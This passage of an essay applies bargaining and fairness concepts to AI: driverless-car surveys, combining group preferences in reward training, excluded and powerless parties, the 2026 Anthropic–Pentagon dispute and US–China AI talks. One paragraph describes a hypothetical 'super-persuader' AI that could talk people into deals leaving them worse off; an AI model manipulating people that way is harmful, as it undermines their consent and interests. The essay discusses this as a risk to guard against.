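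Russell also objects to the opposite design, a robot that considers only its owner's preferences, because some owners care nothing for other people. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, an Overcoming Bias review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson criticises Russell's insistence that such loyal AIs cannot be allowed.

Surveys about driverless cars provide some evidence of what buyers would accept. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys in the United States about cars that might have to sacrifice their passengers to save more people. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

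Far fewer wanted to own such a car. In one survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In another survey, of 393 people, the median was 59 if the government left the cars' programming unregulated and 21 if it required them to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a requirement could delay the adoption of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

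The car these buyers rejected may still have been safer for them than driving. Suppose the risk of death is 100 on some scale for someone who drives, 10 in a self-protective driverless car and 11 in one that minimises casualties. The casualty-minimising car removes 89% of the risk of driving but is one point riskier than the self-protective car, so buyers lose by accepting it only if the self-protective car is on sale as a fallback. Yet participants were also reluctant to buy when regulation would have made casualty-minimising cars the only driverless option. Either they weren't comparing the car with driving, or the thought of being sacrificed mattered more to them than their overall risk. The surveys described the sacrifice itself, which may have encouraged participants to focus on it.

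Later papers give reasons not to rely too heavily on the results. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that participants who imagined themselves alone in the car slightly preferred the casualty-minimising one. Most cars carry only the driver, so the conflict may be weaker than the family scenarios suggest. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from public surveys. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves say attitudes to a new issue may change. Someone's rating of an imaginary car is also weak evidence of what a government would do with a powerful AI.

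### Training on the preferences of several groups

Developers already have to combine different people's preferences when they train language models. They commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then use these choices to fit a numerical reward to each answer. They then train the model to produce answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the version it started from, called the reference model.

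If groups of people disagree, the developer can fit separate rewards for each group. It could then maximise the reward of the worst-off group, which corresponds to equal levels, or maximise the smallest gain over the reference model, which corresponds to equal gains. Suppose it has two candidates for the new model:

| Model | Reward for group A | Reward for group B | Lowest reward | Gains over reference |
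|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6 | 2 | 2 | – |
| First candidate | 5 | 5 | 5 | −1 and 3 |
| Second candidate | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 and 2 |

Maximising the lowest reward selects the first candidate, which group A likes less than the reference model, whereas maximising the smallest gain selects the second candidate, which both groups prefer to the reference.

The first method has another problem, because the data do not determine the level of each group's reward. In the usual statistical model, the probability that a group prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

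$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to all of group B's rewards would fit its choices equally well. Its rewards for the two candidates would then be 15 and 14, so group A would have the lowest reward in both cases, and the first method would switch to the second candidate. The gains would stay the same. This is the practical form of a problem described at the start: equal levels needs a common zero, while equal gains does not.

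Equalising gains still requires a common unit, and the comparisons provide a poor one. If group B's members chose less consistently, the fitted differences between its rewards would be smaller. Real improvements for that group would then look smaller, and the method would favour it more, so a group could benefit from answering carelessly.

The gains are also weak evidence of consent unless the reference model is what a group would use if it rejected the new one. This is often true for the developer, who can decline to release the update. Users can keep the reference model if they have their own copy, but users of an online service depend on the developer to keep offering it. Many would switch to a competitor instead. If group A could get 9 from a competing model, it would reject both candidates, even though the second is better for it than the reference.

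A government with its own AI industry would compare the new model with what that industry could build. A group with no good alternative might accept something much worse than the reference model. Measuring gains from the reference model can ensure that an update doesn't harm any group, but that is different from securing each group's consent. The same is true of the baseline in *Maximin Relative Improvement*.

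### People with no power to refuse

The third party in the example gets 20 under equal gains only if the other two treat it as a party. If they can build the shared system without it and still get 150, they can split the surplus of 60 equally and end at 90 and 60, leaving the third party with nothing. Being included can therefore matter more to the weakest party than which rule the others choose.

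If the first two could get only 140 without the third party, its participation would be worth 10 to them, and they would refuse any agreement that gave it more, including the 20 it gets under equal gains. To get more than they contribute, parties that contribute little need the others to care about them, or a rule that does not depend on the others' consent.

People outside the agreement can also end up worse off than if nobody had built the system. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but shares the risk that it destroys humanity. They argue that fairness requires that she also share in the benefits. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of costing her 100 units of welfare. To be no worse off on average, she would need a benefit of at least 11.1 units if the project succeeds, because $0.9 \times 11.1$ is about 10. The reason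 for applying the participation condition to her is moral, since she cannot enforce it and the project would go ahead without her.

Helping everyone might cost the powerful very little. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output would pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. They argue that in such a rich world, the most important thing is that others get more than nothing. In the three-party example, 5% of the total would be 7.5, less than half of what the third party gets under equal gains. Such a guaranteed minimum still requires some generosity, but much less than equal gains or equal levels.

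Fewer people may have the power to refuse in the future. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* considers how democracies could keep their checks and balances if people lose traditional forms of bargaining power. A government that can replace workers and soldiers with AI has less reason to fear that they will stop cooperating. Forethought's suggestions include buying military AI from several providers, having several branches of government oversee it, and giving citizens access to superintelligent advisers.

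Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into accepting almost any deal. People might then agree to deals that leave them worse off than they would be without one, so their consent would no longer be evidence that they benefit. One remedy is to treat consent as valid only if the person had help from a qualified AI adviser.

Some beings cannot bargain. Yudkowsky would start with the wishes of existing humans and let those wishes determine whether to include chimpanzees. Infants are a harder case, because an infant's wishes, extrapolated without any adult's wishes, might not lead to a life that adults would recognise as good.

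If digital minds count as parties, their owners can copy them to claim a larger share. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the same problem for voting. Suppose the first party creates three digital minds, controls what they receive, and gets each counted as a party with a fallback of zero. Equal gains then divides the surplus of 60 among six parties instead of three, so each gains 10 and the first party collects 40 instead of 20. Equal levels has the same weakness. A rule that protects those who cannot refuse therefore also needs limits on who can be counted as a party.

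### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the US military and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is an example of a powerful party refusing limits on an AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

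On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes as a ban from military contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, considering the designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

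Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

The Pentagon would not accept an AI whose supplier limited its use, and Anthropic would not supply one without limits. If they had only failed to agree, each would have turned to its fallback: the Pentagon would have bought from other companies, and Anthropic would have sold to other customers. The designation went further by excluding Claude from the military's supply chain. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government says it was protecting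 national security.

The two descriptions imply different baselines. If the designation is a penalty for refusing, it works like the threats discussed earlier and worsens the supplier's fallback. If it is a precaution against a real risk, it is part of the buyer's own decision to walk away. The participation condition is measured against the supplier's existing fallback, so it gives the same result in both cases. The courts have had to ask whether the government was entitled to change that fallback.

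The appeals court also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A powerful party may therefore reject an AI even if it likes the AI's current behaviour, because someone else could change that behaviour later. Equal gains today would not satisfy a party with this worry.

### The talks between the United States and China

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September 2026 that the two leading AI powers had just held their first AI dialogue, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Two days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they had agreed to hold further talks by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis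 communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the United States calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. Both governments say the purpose of the talks is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

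BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails". The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected global regulation. The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

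The two governments can easily accept a channel for reporting incidents because it requires little of each, could prevent a disaster that would harm both, and leaves each free to develop its own AI. They can agree to it without measuring what each gains, so their agreement is no evidence of whether they would prefer equal gains or equal levels. They would have to choose between the two to agree on a shared system or a limit on how much computing power each may use.

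They would also have to estimate each other's fallbacks while trying to change them. The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance reports. If the restrictions slow China's progress, they reduce what China could get without an agreement, and a rule based on fallbacks would then give China less. China might prefer to wait until it can make better chips itself, while the United States might fear that any agreement it signs now will not survive such a shift in power.

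The Shenzhen talks also covered about 60 billion dollars in tariff reductions and larger Chinese purchases of American farm products. Concessions like these could compensate a government that gave up more on AI, which would bring the negotiations closer to the simple case in which welfare is transferable. None of the reports describes either side making such an exchange.
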